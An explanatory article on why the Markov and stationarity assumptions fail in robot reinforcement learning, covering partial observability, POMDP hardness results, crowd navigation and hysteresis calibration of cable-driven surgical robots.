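# Why the Markov assumption fails in robot reinforcement learning, and what that does to training and safety

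## The Markov assumption and what reinforcement learning builds on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Robotics researchers use it to teach machines to walk, drive and grasp, and some are trying it on surgical robots. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that, given the robot's present situation and action, knowing its past would not improve predictions of what happens next. This is the Markov assumption, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. The algorithms usually also assume that the rules of prediction stay the same over time, and real robots violate both assumptions.

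A walking robot carrying a load on its back is a simple case. In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a policy (the rule a robot uses to choose actions from its inputs) for a four-legged robot named the Lite3. Training took about four hours on a laptop, entirely in simulation, where the robots carried at most 3 kg of extra mass. They then ran the policy on the physical robot and added weight half a kilogram at a time. The robot fell when the added weight reached 6.5 kg. In simulation, with the body at three times its normal 5.6 kg, the policy's success rate was 0%. The policy's inputs included joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity, the body's rotation rate, the commanded speed and the policy's own previous command, but not the load.

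The robot fell both because it could not sense the load and because it had never practiced with one so heavy. A second policy from the same experiment helps separate these causes. It trained with the same range of masses but had one more input, an estimate of how far the joints' motion departed from what the motor commands should have produced. This policy walked with 8.5 kg. Since both had the same practice, the extra input accounts for the difference. Practice also matters. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025) reports tests on another quadruped, the Unitree Go2, with a 2.5 kg load 7 cm off center. A policy trained with a constant body mass failed all ten attempts. One trained with up to 3 kg of added mass, and with somewhat harder pushes, succeeded in all ten but failed every time at 5 kg.

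A robot can cope with some of what it cannot sense. How much it can cope with, and what happens to learning and safety guarantees beyond that limit, depend on the algorithms' assumptions.

### The Markov decision process

The standard form for a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. The field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), presents it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Later introductions, such as Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), keep the same notation.

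At each time step $t$, the learning program, or agent, is in a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, a single number, and arrives in a new state $S_{t+1}$. The transition probabilities $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ give the chance of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the Lite3, an action is a set of target joint angles. The reward rises as the robot's speed approaches the commanded speed and falls with wasted torque, jerky motion and collisions.

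Sutton and Barto treat everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including the robot's own motors, linkages and sensors. Gear wear inside the robot is therefore a change in the environment.

What the agent should maximize is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 10. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$, and $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

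The agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance, so it has to learn from experience. It needs so much experience that most walking robots train in simulation. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) ran 1.2 billion simulated time steps in about 24 hours on an ordinary desktop computer. Their robot uses 100 commands per second, so this is equivalent to roughly 139 days of continuous operation, and the simulation restarted the robot after every fall.

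### A property of the description

A state has the Markov property if, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward:

$$\Pr(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, \dots, S_0, A_0) = \Pr(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

The equation requires only that the state retain everything useful from the past, as Machado explains in lecture slides for a University of Alberta course. The state can omit other things worth knowing, and what comes next can still be partly random, as long as knowing more about the past would not improve the prediction.

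Sutton and Barto call the Markov property a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state". Suppose the state of a cart on a straight track is described only by its position, and the cart is at 2.0 m with nobody pushing it. If it was at 1.9 m a tenth of a second ago, it is rolling forward at 1 m/s and will reach 2.1 m a tenth of a second from now. If it was at 2.1 m, it is rolling back and will reach 1.9 m. The same present position can lead to different next positions depending on where the cart was before, so position alone lacks the Markov property.

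If the description also includes velocity, the next position is the present position plus velocity times elapsed time, and the next velocity follows from the present one and the push. Older positions add no further information. Only the description of the cart has changed. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter from Harvey Mudd College, makes the same point with a helicopter, whose past positions matter only if the description leaves out its velocity.

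Two successive positions would also work, since their difference gives the velocity. Engineers often use this trick. The physical Lite3 cannot measure its own forward speed directly, and Yang and colleagues found that giving the policy its five most recent observations instead of one was critical for reducing vibration. The complete history of observations and actions always has the Markov property, because it leaves out none of the past, but it grows at every step, so it is rarely practical as a state.

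Partial observability, where the observation leaves out part of the state, can break the Markov property for what the robot does observe. Suppose a cart has a mass of 2 kg and a motor pushes it with 4 newtons for a tenth of a second. It gains 0.2 m/s. With 2 kg of cargo on board, the same push adds only 0.1 m/s. If the cart always runs empty, its mass is a constant inside the transition probabilities, and the state doesn't need to include it. But if the cargo differs from run to run and no sensor weighs it, position and velocity are no longer enough, because the cart's response to the last push also helps predict its response to the next one.

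### Stationarity

The second assumption, stationarity, is that the transition probabilities and rewards are the same at all times. If $p_t(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the chance, at time $t$, that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$, then

$$p_t = p \quad \text{for every } t$$

Textbooks seldom give it a line of its own. It enters with the notation, since the function $p$ carries no time index.

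Either assumption can fail without the other. The cart described by position alone violates the Markov assumption because its past positions help predict its next one, even though the rules governing its motion never change. A robot on a wet floor that dries on a fixed schedule can be Markov but not stationary. At any given minute, its position, speed and command may predict its next position as well as its whole history would, but the probabilities differ between minute five and minute fifty.

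The two are easy to confuse in practice because one physical event can count as a failure of either, depending on what the state includes. In one simulation, Yang and colleagues doubled the robot's torso mass from 5.6 to 11.2 kg three seconds into a walk, and the plain policy's average error in forward speed rose from about 0.075 to 0.125 m/s. If the state includes mass, the state jumped while the rules of motion stayed fixed; otherwise, the rules themselves changed.

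In theory, a designer can therefore always restore stationarity by including whatever changes in the state. This helps the robot only if it can sense or infer what was added. Otherwise, the changing rule becomes a hidden variable. Adding clock time to the state also restores stationarity in theory, but it helps a learner little because each moment occurs only once, leaving no repeated experience to average over.

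### Where the Bellman equation uses each assumption

Nearly every reinforcement learning algorithm relies on a relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that can follow it. The derivation starts from the fact that a return is the next reward plus the discounted remainder, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. The value of $s$ is the average of this sum over everything that can follow when the agent is in $s$ at time $t$. Working out that average over the possible actions, next states and rewards leaves one awkward quantity, the expected remainder given everything known so far:

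$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{t+1} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a, R_{t+1} = r, S_{t+1} = s']$$

By the Markov property, once the agent is in $s'$, the previous state and action don't affect what follows, so the expression simplifies to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1} = s']$.

This is the expected return from $s'$ counted from time $t+1$, whereas the calculation for $s$ started at time $t$. Stationarity, along with a policy that stays fixed, makes the starting time irrelevant, so the same function $v_\pi$ can serve for both states. The result is the Bellman equation:

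$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,]$$

If only stationarity fails, a version of the equation still holds, with $p_t$ in place of $p$, $v_t$ on the left and $v_{t+1}$ on the right, but each time step has its own value function. If only the Markov property fails, the expected remaining return depends on how the agent reached $s'$, so no equation can be written in terms of states alone, and values have to be assigned to whole histories.

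### One Q-learning update

Q-learning is a widely used algorithm that turns this relation into a procedure. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how large a part of the error each step removes.

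Santana describes a toy world in which an agent is on either hard ground or sand and can move or stay. Moving from hard ground takes the agent to the sand with probability 0.8; otherwise it slips and remains on hard ground. Staying on the sand earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. For a worked example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and suppose the current estimate for moving from hard ground is 2 and the best estimate for any action on the sand is 5. The agent moves, earns 0 and reaches the sand. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, the error is $4.5 - 2 = 2.5$, and the new estimate is $2 + 0.1 \times 2.5 = 2.25$.

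The correct values in this world are 10 for staying on the sand and about 8.8 for moving toward it. The update moved the estimate in the right direction, but its target, 4.5, was based on a poor guess about the sand. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the run to end, but it also passes errors from state to state. The alternative is to average complete observed returns, an approach Sutton and Barto classify as Monte Carlo.

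This calculation relies on both assumptions. The Markov property lets it use 5 for the sand however the agent got there. Stationarity means the chance of slipping stays at one in five, and the estimate for moving will settle near 8.8 only if that holds and the agent tries the move many times.

A table cannot hold a value for every possible camera image or combination of thirty joint readings, so a neural network estimates $Q$ instead. Such systems usually store their experience in a replay buffer, a large memory of single transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ that the algorithm samples at random for training. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists the replay buffer among the techniques that stabilize learning with neural networks. A stored transition does not include what happened before it, so the method relies on $s$ containing everything relevant about the past. The algorithm may also reuse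 a transition long after it was recorded, which assumes that the same action in the same state would still have the same consequences.

The walking policies above were trained instead with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly from fresh batches of experience and has no such replay buffer. PPO still trains a value function alongside the policy and uses it to estimate which actions turned out better than expected.

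### Why researchers make the assumption

Reinforcement learning relies on the Markov assumption mainly because it makes learning tractable. A robot with only ten possible observations could meet $10^{50}$ different sequences in fifty steps, which take half a second at 100 steps per second. If the robot needs only its current observation, it has ten situations to learn about. The Bellman equation then gives one equation per state, and Santana notes that algorithms do not need to store the whole history of interaction.

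The assumption also held well enough in the domains where reinforcement learning first succeeded. A checkers position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, and the rules do not change. In a video game, a stack of recent frames shows which way a ball is moving, though a single frame does not. A physics simulator stores the full state in memory, so Yang and colleagues, for instance, could give their value function the true payload and friction during training, even though the policy would not have them on the real robot.

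*The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) lists what a learning algorithm has in simulation but lacks in the real world: a reset to the starting position after each attempt, a ready-made reward, and a low-dimensional Markov state. In place of that state, the robot has only its onboard sensors.

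## Partial observability: when sensors do not show the whole state

The standard model for a robot that must rely on its sensors alone is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which researchers have worked on since the 1960s. It keeps the underlying Markov decision process but separates the state, which determines what happens next, from the observation, which is all the robot receives.

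### The model and the belief

A POMDP has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards as a Markov decision process. It adds a set of possible observations and, for each state $s$, the probability $O(o \mid s)$ that the sensors report $o$. It also needs a starting distribution over states, because the robot may not know where it begins. At each step the robot acts, the state changes, and the sensors report an observation of the new state. The robot must choose its next action based on its past observations and actions. For the Lite3 with weights on its back, the load is part of the state but not of the observation.

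A POMDP is an ordinary Markov decision process if the observation always equals the state, but a camera image does not show the whole state. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) point out that a single image leaves out a robot's velocity and may miss whatever is behind an obstacle or outside the field of view.

Since one observation can fit several states, the robot needs a way to combine evidence over time. The belief $b(s)$ is a probability distribution over the possible states, computed from past observations and actions. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief, here in the form used by Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*:

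$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{x} O(o \mid x) \sum_{s} p(x \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

The sum in the numerator updates the old belief to account for the robot's movement. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot is standing still and is equally likely to be facing a door or a wall. Its sensor reports "door" with probability 0.8 at a door and 0.3 at a wall. After one such report, the probability of a door is

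$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

A second "door" report raises it to 0.88. If the second report is "wall" instead, it drops to 0.43.

The robot's belief should also change when it moves. Suppose the corridor alternates between doors and wall panels, and a command to advance by one panel works nine times in ten; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays put. If the robot was 73% sure it was at a door before the command, it should be only 32% sure afterward. A "door" report at that point raises the belief to just 55%, although the same report gave 73% before the robot moved.

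What the robot should do depends on its belief. Suppose driving forward gives a reward of 1 at a door and −3 at a wall. If the robot believes with probability 0.73 that it is at a door, driving forward has an expected reward of −0.09; at 0.88, the expected reward is 0.51. At 0.73, the robot should therefore look again before it moves. With a discount of 0.9, a plan to look once more and drive forward only after a second "door" report is worth about 0.30, even though looking itself gives no reward. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the robot already knows the state, so actions that only gather information are never useful.

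The belief update assumes that the sensor's errors are independent from one report to the next. If the sensor mistakes a poster on the wall for a door, the second report will repeat the mistake and should not change the belief. A designer can fix this by including the poster in the state, but only after realizing that posters are a problem.

When those probabilities are right, the belief has the Markov property, so the Bellman equation applies again with beliefs in place of states:

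$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. This solves the problem in principle, but in practice there are far too many beliefs. For a door and a wall, the belief is a single number, but for 100 states it is a list of 100 probabilities. Even if each probability must be a multiple of one tenth, there are about 43 trillion such lists.

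### Two rooms that look alike

Some robots act on the current observation alone, without keeping a belief about the state. The drawback is clearest under perceptual aliasing, where different states produce the same observation. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a minimal example with two states, which can be pictured as two identical rooms.

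In room 1, action $a$ moves the robot to room 2 and earns +1, while action $b$ leaves it in room 1 and earns −1. In room 2, $b$ moves the robot back to room 1 and earns +1, while $a$ leaves it in room 2 and earns −1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot starts in room 1.

| Policy | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate, starting with $a$ | +1, +1, +1, … | 10 |
| Alternate, starting with $b$ | −1, +1, +1, … | 8 |
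| Flip a coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always $a$ | +1, −1, −1, … | −8 |
| Always $b$ | −1, −1, −1, … | −10 |

A robot that could see the room number would earn 10. A robot that can't see it, and has no memory or randomness, must take the same action in both rooms and can earn at most −8. The coin flip does better because it is wrong only half the time. A robot that knows it starts in room 1 can do very slightly better than the coin flip by choosing $a$ about 53% of the time, which earns 0.03, the most any memoryless policy can earn.

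In this case, the robot only needs to remember its last action to know which room it is in. Action $a$ always leaves it in room 2 and action $b$ always leaves it in room 1, wherever it started. The view of the room alone lacks the Markov property because the last action adds information about the state that the view does not contain.

Singh and colleagues used the example to prove that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. This is partly because the rewards can be made as large as one likes, so the loss relative to the range of possible returns is more informative. Returns in the example run from −10 to 10, and a robot restricted to one fixed action loses 18 of those 20 points. They concluded that there is no basis for the general hope that reinforcement learning gets only gradually worse as a problem becomes less Markov. They also acknowledged evidence that treating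 sensor readings as states works well on particular problems.

In a Markov decision process, some policy is always best from every state at once. Another example from Singh and colleagues shows that this can fail for memoryless policies when the robot cannot observe the whole state. One starting place leads into the first of two rooms that look alike, and another leads into the second. The action that earns 100 in one room loses 100 in the other, so a memoryless policy that favors the first starting place hurts the second by the same amount. Whether the policy is good then depends on how often the robot starts in each place. They proposed judging policies by average reward per step instead, and allowing random policies. Q-learning can do neither, because it looks for a single best action per observation.

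### Hardness results

Memory helps a lot, but computing the best policy that uses all of it can be hard. Theorists have shown that no efficient method can do this for every POMDP, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

In planning, the transition and observation probabilities are all known, and only the policy has to be found. This is easy when the full state is observed. If the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most $K$, standard methods need on the order of $K^4$ operations, or 100 million for $K = 100$. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class and at least as hard as NP-complete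 problems, for which nobody has found a fast general method.

They also showed that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, there is most likely no general way to carry out the best policy with modest memory and computation at each step. This matters for robots because a neural network policy is trained for a long time on large computers, then has only a few milliseconds to compute each command on a small one.

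Finding the best policy is still hard when the policy has no memory. Michael Littman showed in 1994 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Even the best memoryless policy may perform poorly. In an example from Kaelbling (1996), an agent is trying to reach a printer, and every memoryless policy without randomness needs infinitely many steps on average because there is some chance that the agent never arrives.

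A robot that has to learn the probabilities faces a separate difficulty, which more computing power cannot remove. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) explain it with a combination lock in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* The robot starts in a hidden good state, and a single wrong action at any step moves it to a hidden bad state for the rest of the attempt. The two states look the same until the last step, when the robot earns 1 if it is still in the good state and 0 otherwise. Because the robot cannot tell how far it got, it can only try whole sequences. With two actions and 30 choices, there are about a billion sequences, and a robot that issues 100 commands a second would need about ten years to try them all.

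These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast and reliable on every POMDP, but they don't show whether a particular robot's POMDP is hard. The lock is hard to learn because its observations contain no information until the end, and few robots have sensors that uninformative. Much of the later theory identifies conditions that exclude such cases.

One of them is observability. It requires that if two beliefs differ, the observations they predict differ by at least a fraction $\gamma$ as much:

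$$\lVert O b - O b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. For the door sensor, moving 0.1 of probability from "wall" to "door" raises the chance of a "door" report by 0.05, so $\gamma$ is 0.5. For two rooms that look exactly alike, $\gamma$ is 0.

Liu and colleagues use a similar condition, which they call weakly revealing. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, acts on it, and adds the outcome to the data. They proved that the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but they note that picking the model is computationally intractable. When a single observation is not informative enough, another version of the algorithm combines several consecutive observations. The number of attempts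 then grows exponentially with the number of observations it has to combine, which they proved is unavoidable.

Golowich and colleagues removed the intractable step. Under observability, their algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time, without assumptions about how the state changes. Quasi-polynomial growth is faster than any polynomial but slower than exponential, roughly like $n^{\log n}$. For $n = 1000$, $n^3$ is a billion, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. The algorithm therefore improves greatly on exponential time but is still impractical to run on a robot.

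*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) gives a weaker condition that is also easier to check. A POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. For the door sensor, believing each report is right at least 70% of the time, so the chance that five guesses in a row are all wrong is at most $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. The robot cannot tell which guess was right, but it can track how likely each past guess is to be the last correct one, which takes much less work than tracking all possible histories. The paper's planning method runs in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed $\rho$.

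The two identical rooms satisfy this condition with $\rho = 0.5$, since a coin flip guesses the room correctly half the time. The same is true of the combination lock. This is consistent with the ten years of trying, because Dobson and colleagues assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities, which for the lock means knowing the combination. When a few states look alike, learning how the world works may be harder than deciding what to do once one knows.

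Practical robot learning usually relies on a cruder method, stacking a few recent observations, like the Lite3's five, in the hope that together they determine the state. Song and colleagues tested this on three simulated bodies, a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid, observed through images. Errors in predicting the true state persisted, especially in the first steps of a run. They concluded that perfect recovery of the state is probably too strong an assumption, but noted that some of the error could come from the prediction network and its training. Weaker assumptions may be enough. If old observations soon stop affecting the belief, a short window is nearly as good as the whole history, and *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) lists proofs of this kind for versions of Q-learning and other common algorithms.

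For robot builders, the most useful lesson comes from Dobson and colleagues, who remark that it is often possible to make a system's observations more informative, even though its dynamics may be impossible to change. The designer of a delivery robot cannot control how people walk, but can add a second camera. The numerical guarantees are less useful because they depend on the number of states and observations, and a camera can produce more distinct images than any of these algorithms could enumerate.

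### Wheeled robots among people

A robot driving through a crowd cannot see people behind a shelf, a corner or another person, and it cannot observe where the people it can see intend to go. Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2025) argue in *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models* that people's beliefs are also hidden from the robot, and that this makes navigation among people a POMDP even where ordinary navigation would not be one.

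Robots in these problems can see only a short distance. The simulated robot in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) senses people within 5 m. If it drives at 1 m/s toward someone walking toward it at 1.4 m/s, they meet about two seconds after the person comes into range. Some of the simulated pedestrians make way for the robot, and others ignore it.

*CoopUQ* (2026) reports a real-world experiment in which two small wheeled robots, ROSMASTER X3s, drove toward set targets among one, two or three pedestrians who had not been told to avoid them. In most runs, each robot's target was the other's starting point. The CoopUQ method forecasts how people will move, accounts for the forecast's uncertainty, and makes the robot swing wide early when someone might emerge from behind an obstruction. It succeeded in every run with one pedestrian, 94% of runs with two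 and 88% with three, for an average of 94%. A competing method, SCOPE, averaged 58% because it reacted only once a pedestrian was fully visible, which often led to collisions.

The gap of 36 percentage points is large, and the collisions happened where hidden people would be expected to cause them. But the experiment compares two complete systems, rather than one system with and without occlusion handling, so some of the gap may have other causes. Even with foresight, the robot sometimes hit a wall when pedestrians surrounded it and left it no free space.

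*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, varying only the robot's initial belief about an occluded pedestrian. With an initial belief of 0, the robot collided in 39% of runs. With 0.2, it collided in 3.3%, and the average time to get past rose only from 6.5 to 7.0 seconds. Raising the initial belief to 0.8 left the collision rate at 3.3% and increased the average time to 8.2 seconds, but it also widened the safety margin, with the minimum distance growing by about 14%. Bayes' rule may explain why 0 is so much worse than 0.2. Zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero, so evidence alone can never make the robot reconsider a possibility it has ruled out.

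A robot can use the same arithmetic to estimate people's hidden intentions. In *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026), a robot has to intercept a moving target in a crowd. For each person, it keeps a separate belief about which of several places they are walking to. Every destination starts out equally likely, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the belief as the person moves. With four exits, each begins at 0.25. If someone takes a step that is three times as likely for a person heading to the first exit as for someone heading to any other, the belief in that exit rises to 0.5, and a second such step raises it to 0.75. The planner considers only the nearest people and computes the next command while the robot carries out the current one. It also assumes that the robot sees everyone's position perfectly, so it does not account for people the sensors miss.

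Temperament can be a hidden variable too. In a test problem from *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025), a robot crosses a hall of people who are either shy and avoid it or curious and gather around it, but it cannot see which are which. With at most one second to plan each step, it reached the far side in all 250 trials, 50 at each of five proportions of curious people. When most people were shy, the robot gradually inferred this and began to head straight for the goal even when someone was in the way, expecting them to move. When curious people surrounded it, it used an action called "yell" to make them step back. The robot thus responded differently to the same observation, a person blocking the path, depending on what it had learned about the crowd.

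### The case for more cameras

If the problem is poor sensing, a robot with enough cameras could treat what it sees as the state. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make this simplification in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* for robot arms that learn by imitating demonstrations. In a footnote, they call it "not exactly true" but "often reasonable with sufficient camera views".

That is plausible for their tasks, in which a robot arm screws a leg onto a table, fits a gear onto a carrier or opens a microwave. The objects are rigid, the workspace is small and fixed, and another camera can cover whatever the first one misses. In their main comparisons, the policies also receive two successive observations, which helps with velocity. Memory still mattered, because people giving demonstrations rely on what they remember and on information the robot does not have, so the same image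 can come with different actions. Zeng and colleagues found that policies with a long enough history performed best and could respond to every new observation instead of carrying out a long sequence of actions blindly.

Better vision helps mobile robots as well. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations*, Bao, Xia and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier methods for reducing pedestrians to points on a map, which leaves out evidence about a person's next step, such as a turned shoulder. Their robot uses camera images to read body poses and infer where people are about to go, and it outperformed the methods they compared it with. But a delivery robot's cameras all view the scene from roughly the same place, so adding more widens the view without showing what is around the corner. Cameras mounted in the building would show that, but only some buildings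 have them.

Other quantities would stay hidden however many cameras the robot had. A closed box looks the same empty or full. A camera may detect the shine of a wet floor, but the robot can tell how well its wheels grip only when they push against it. Images of tissue do not directly show how stiff it is, and the tension in a cable inside a robot's arm is invisible from outside. Cameras also cannot show which way a person will turn if the person has not yet decided. To estimate most of these, the robot has to act, observe how things respond, and remember both the action and the response.

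In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) changed the mass and damping of simulated bodies without including the change in the policy's input. The bodies would have looked the same on camera. The training data came from bodies with these values at half and one and a half times normal, and the tests used normal and double values. Policies with a memory of the last 32 steps did better than those without one.

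## Memory in the robot's own body: cable stretch, motor lag and delay

A robot can fail to observe even its own body. Many surgical robots move their tools with cables, which lets designers put the heavy motors at the base and keep the arms thin and light. The encoders, which measure rotation, are usually at the motors too, because wiring and sterilization make it hard to put them at the joints. The robot therefore measures how far each motor has turned but has to infer where the tool is.

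Cables stretch, rub and go slack, so a joint's angle can differ from its motor's. Suppose a joint can sit anywhere within 2° of its motor's angle, and the motor moves it only after taking up the slack. If the motor turns up to 30°, the joint stops at 28°. If the motor continues to 40° and comes back to 30°, the joint stops at 32°. The motor's encoder reads 30° both times. If the motor now turns forward by 1°, a joint at 28° moves to 29°, but a joint at 32° stays where it is.

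A mechanism has hysteresis when its position depends on its earlier movements as well as on the present command. The current encoder reading then lacks the Markov property, since past readings help predict how the joint will respond. A surgeon steering the robot by hand can see the tool and correct the error in its position, but a program that relies only on the encoders cannot make that visual correction.

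### Calibrating the da Vinci

In *Efficiently Calibrating Cable-Driven Surgical Robots with RGBD Fiducial Sensing* (2020), Hwang, Thananjeyan and colleagues measured these errors on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical robot. They attached colored 3D-printed spheres to the instrument, four near the jaws and two on the shaft, and tracked them with a camera that records color and depth. They calculated the true joint angles from the spheres' positions and compared these angles with the commanded ones.

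The three joints that position the arm were accurate to within 0.07° or 0.3 mm, while the three joints of the tool had typical errors of 10.7°, 11.0° and 20.6°. When either of two tool joints moved, the other moved too, even though its command stayed constant.

The team then compared 13 models for predicting the tool's true joint angles. They included linear models, ordinary neural networks, and recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one input to the next. All improved when they received earlier commands as well as the present one. The best was a recurrent network with a window of four commands.

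A program tries out each command on the model before sending it to the robot. It starts with the desired angles, predicts where the tool would end up, shifts the command by half the predicted error, and repeats this three times. The team tested the method on peg transfer, a standard exercise for surgeons in training, in which the robot moves six blocks from one set of pegs to another and back. The robot did not use the camera to correct its movements along the way.

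| Training data | Time to collect | Mean tracking error | Successful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncalibrated) | – | 2.96 mm | 39.4% (67 of 170) |
| 4,000 random movements | 66 minutes | 2.05 mm | 69.2% (146 of 211) |
| 1,800 pick-and-place movements | 31 minutes | 0.65 mm | 96.7% (232 of 240) |

An expert surgical resident had achieved 95.8% in an earlier study with a different setup. The smaller training set worked much better than the larger one, probably because the robot's history matters. Random movements produce so many different command sequences that 4,000 samples cover few of them. Pick-and-place movements repeat similar sequences, so the network was trained on histories like those in the test.

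The study calibrated the arm without using reinforcement learning. The network learned from pairs of commands and measured angles, with no reward or trial and error, and a separate program planned the movements. A reinforcement learning policy on the same arm would be affected by the same hidden state, though, and could use the same correction. The model fits only one arm and instrument, so a new instrument needs new data. The robot stopped after every command to give the camera time, so the study did not measure continuous motion.

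A follow-up, *Automating Surgical Peg Transfer* (Hwang, Ichnowski and colleagues, 2023), compared an improved system with a surgical resident and nine volunteers over 3,384 transfers. The system was as accurate as the resident, and faster and more consistent than any of the people.

Another approach adds a different measurement instead of a history. In *Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots*, Peng, Lewis and colleagues (2024) calibrated the RAVEN-II, a research robot whose tool tip is otherwise off by about 20 mm on average. They temporarily mounted encoders on the joints and trained a network to predict the errors from the robot's own position readings and motor torques. Torque helps because a cable under more tension stretches more. A 2026 University of Washington dissertation, *AI-Enhanced Control for Surgical Robots*, tested different sets of inputs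 and confirmed that positions and torques were both important.

Calibrating the RAVEN-II took 8 to 21 minutes and reduced the errors of its three positioning joints to 0.104°, 0.120° and 0.118 mm. Over six hours of heavily loaded operation, the errors stayed within 0.855°, 0.432° and 0.181 mm. These are still far smaller than the errors without calibration, but the first joint's error grew to as much as eight times its value just after calibration.

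### Longer cables and softer bodies

Flexible instruments, which reach organs through the mouth or another natural opening, have much longer cables. Park, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Hysteresis Compensation of Flexible Continuum Manipulator using RGBD Sensing*, built one with 2.5 m cables, compared with less than half a meter on the da Vinci. Their best network needed the last 80 commands instead of four. The robot's smaller steps account for part of the difference, but the window also covered more time, about 40 seconds instead of about 4. Calibration reduced the average position error from 13.7 to 5.29 mm, which is still too large for much surgical work. Collecting the data took 256 minutes.

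The error also depends on how the patient's anatomy bends the tube. A cable sliding through a curved sheath loses tension to friction. In the simplest model, the tension that reaches the tool is

$$T_{\text{out}} = T_{\text{in}}\, e^{-\mu \Phi}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $\Phi$ is the total angle through which the sheath bends, in radians. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, a sheath that bends through half a turn transmits 53% of the pull, while one that bends through a full turn transmits only 28%. A model fitted to one shape will therefore be wrong for another.

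Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *PRTL*, measure this effect with an extra cable that runs down the tube, around a pulley and back, so both ends are at the base. Before the instrument starts work, the robot pulls on this cable for ten seconds and compares the tensions at the two ends to calculate how the working cable will behave. In tests with four tube shapes, this reduced tension errors by about 85% compared with no correction. The robot has to repeat the measurement whenever the tube changes shape.

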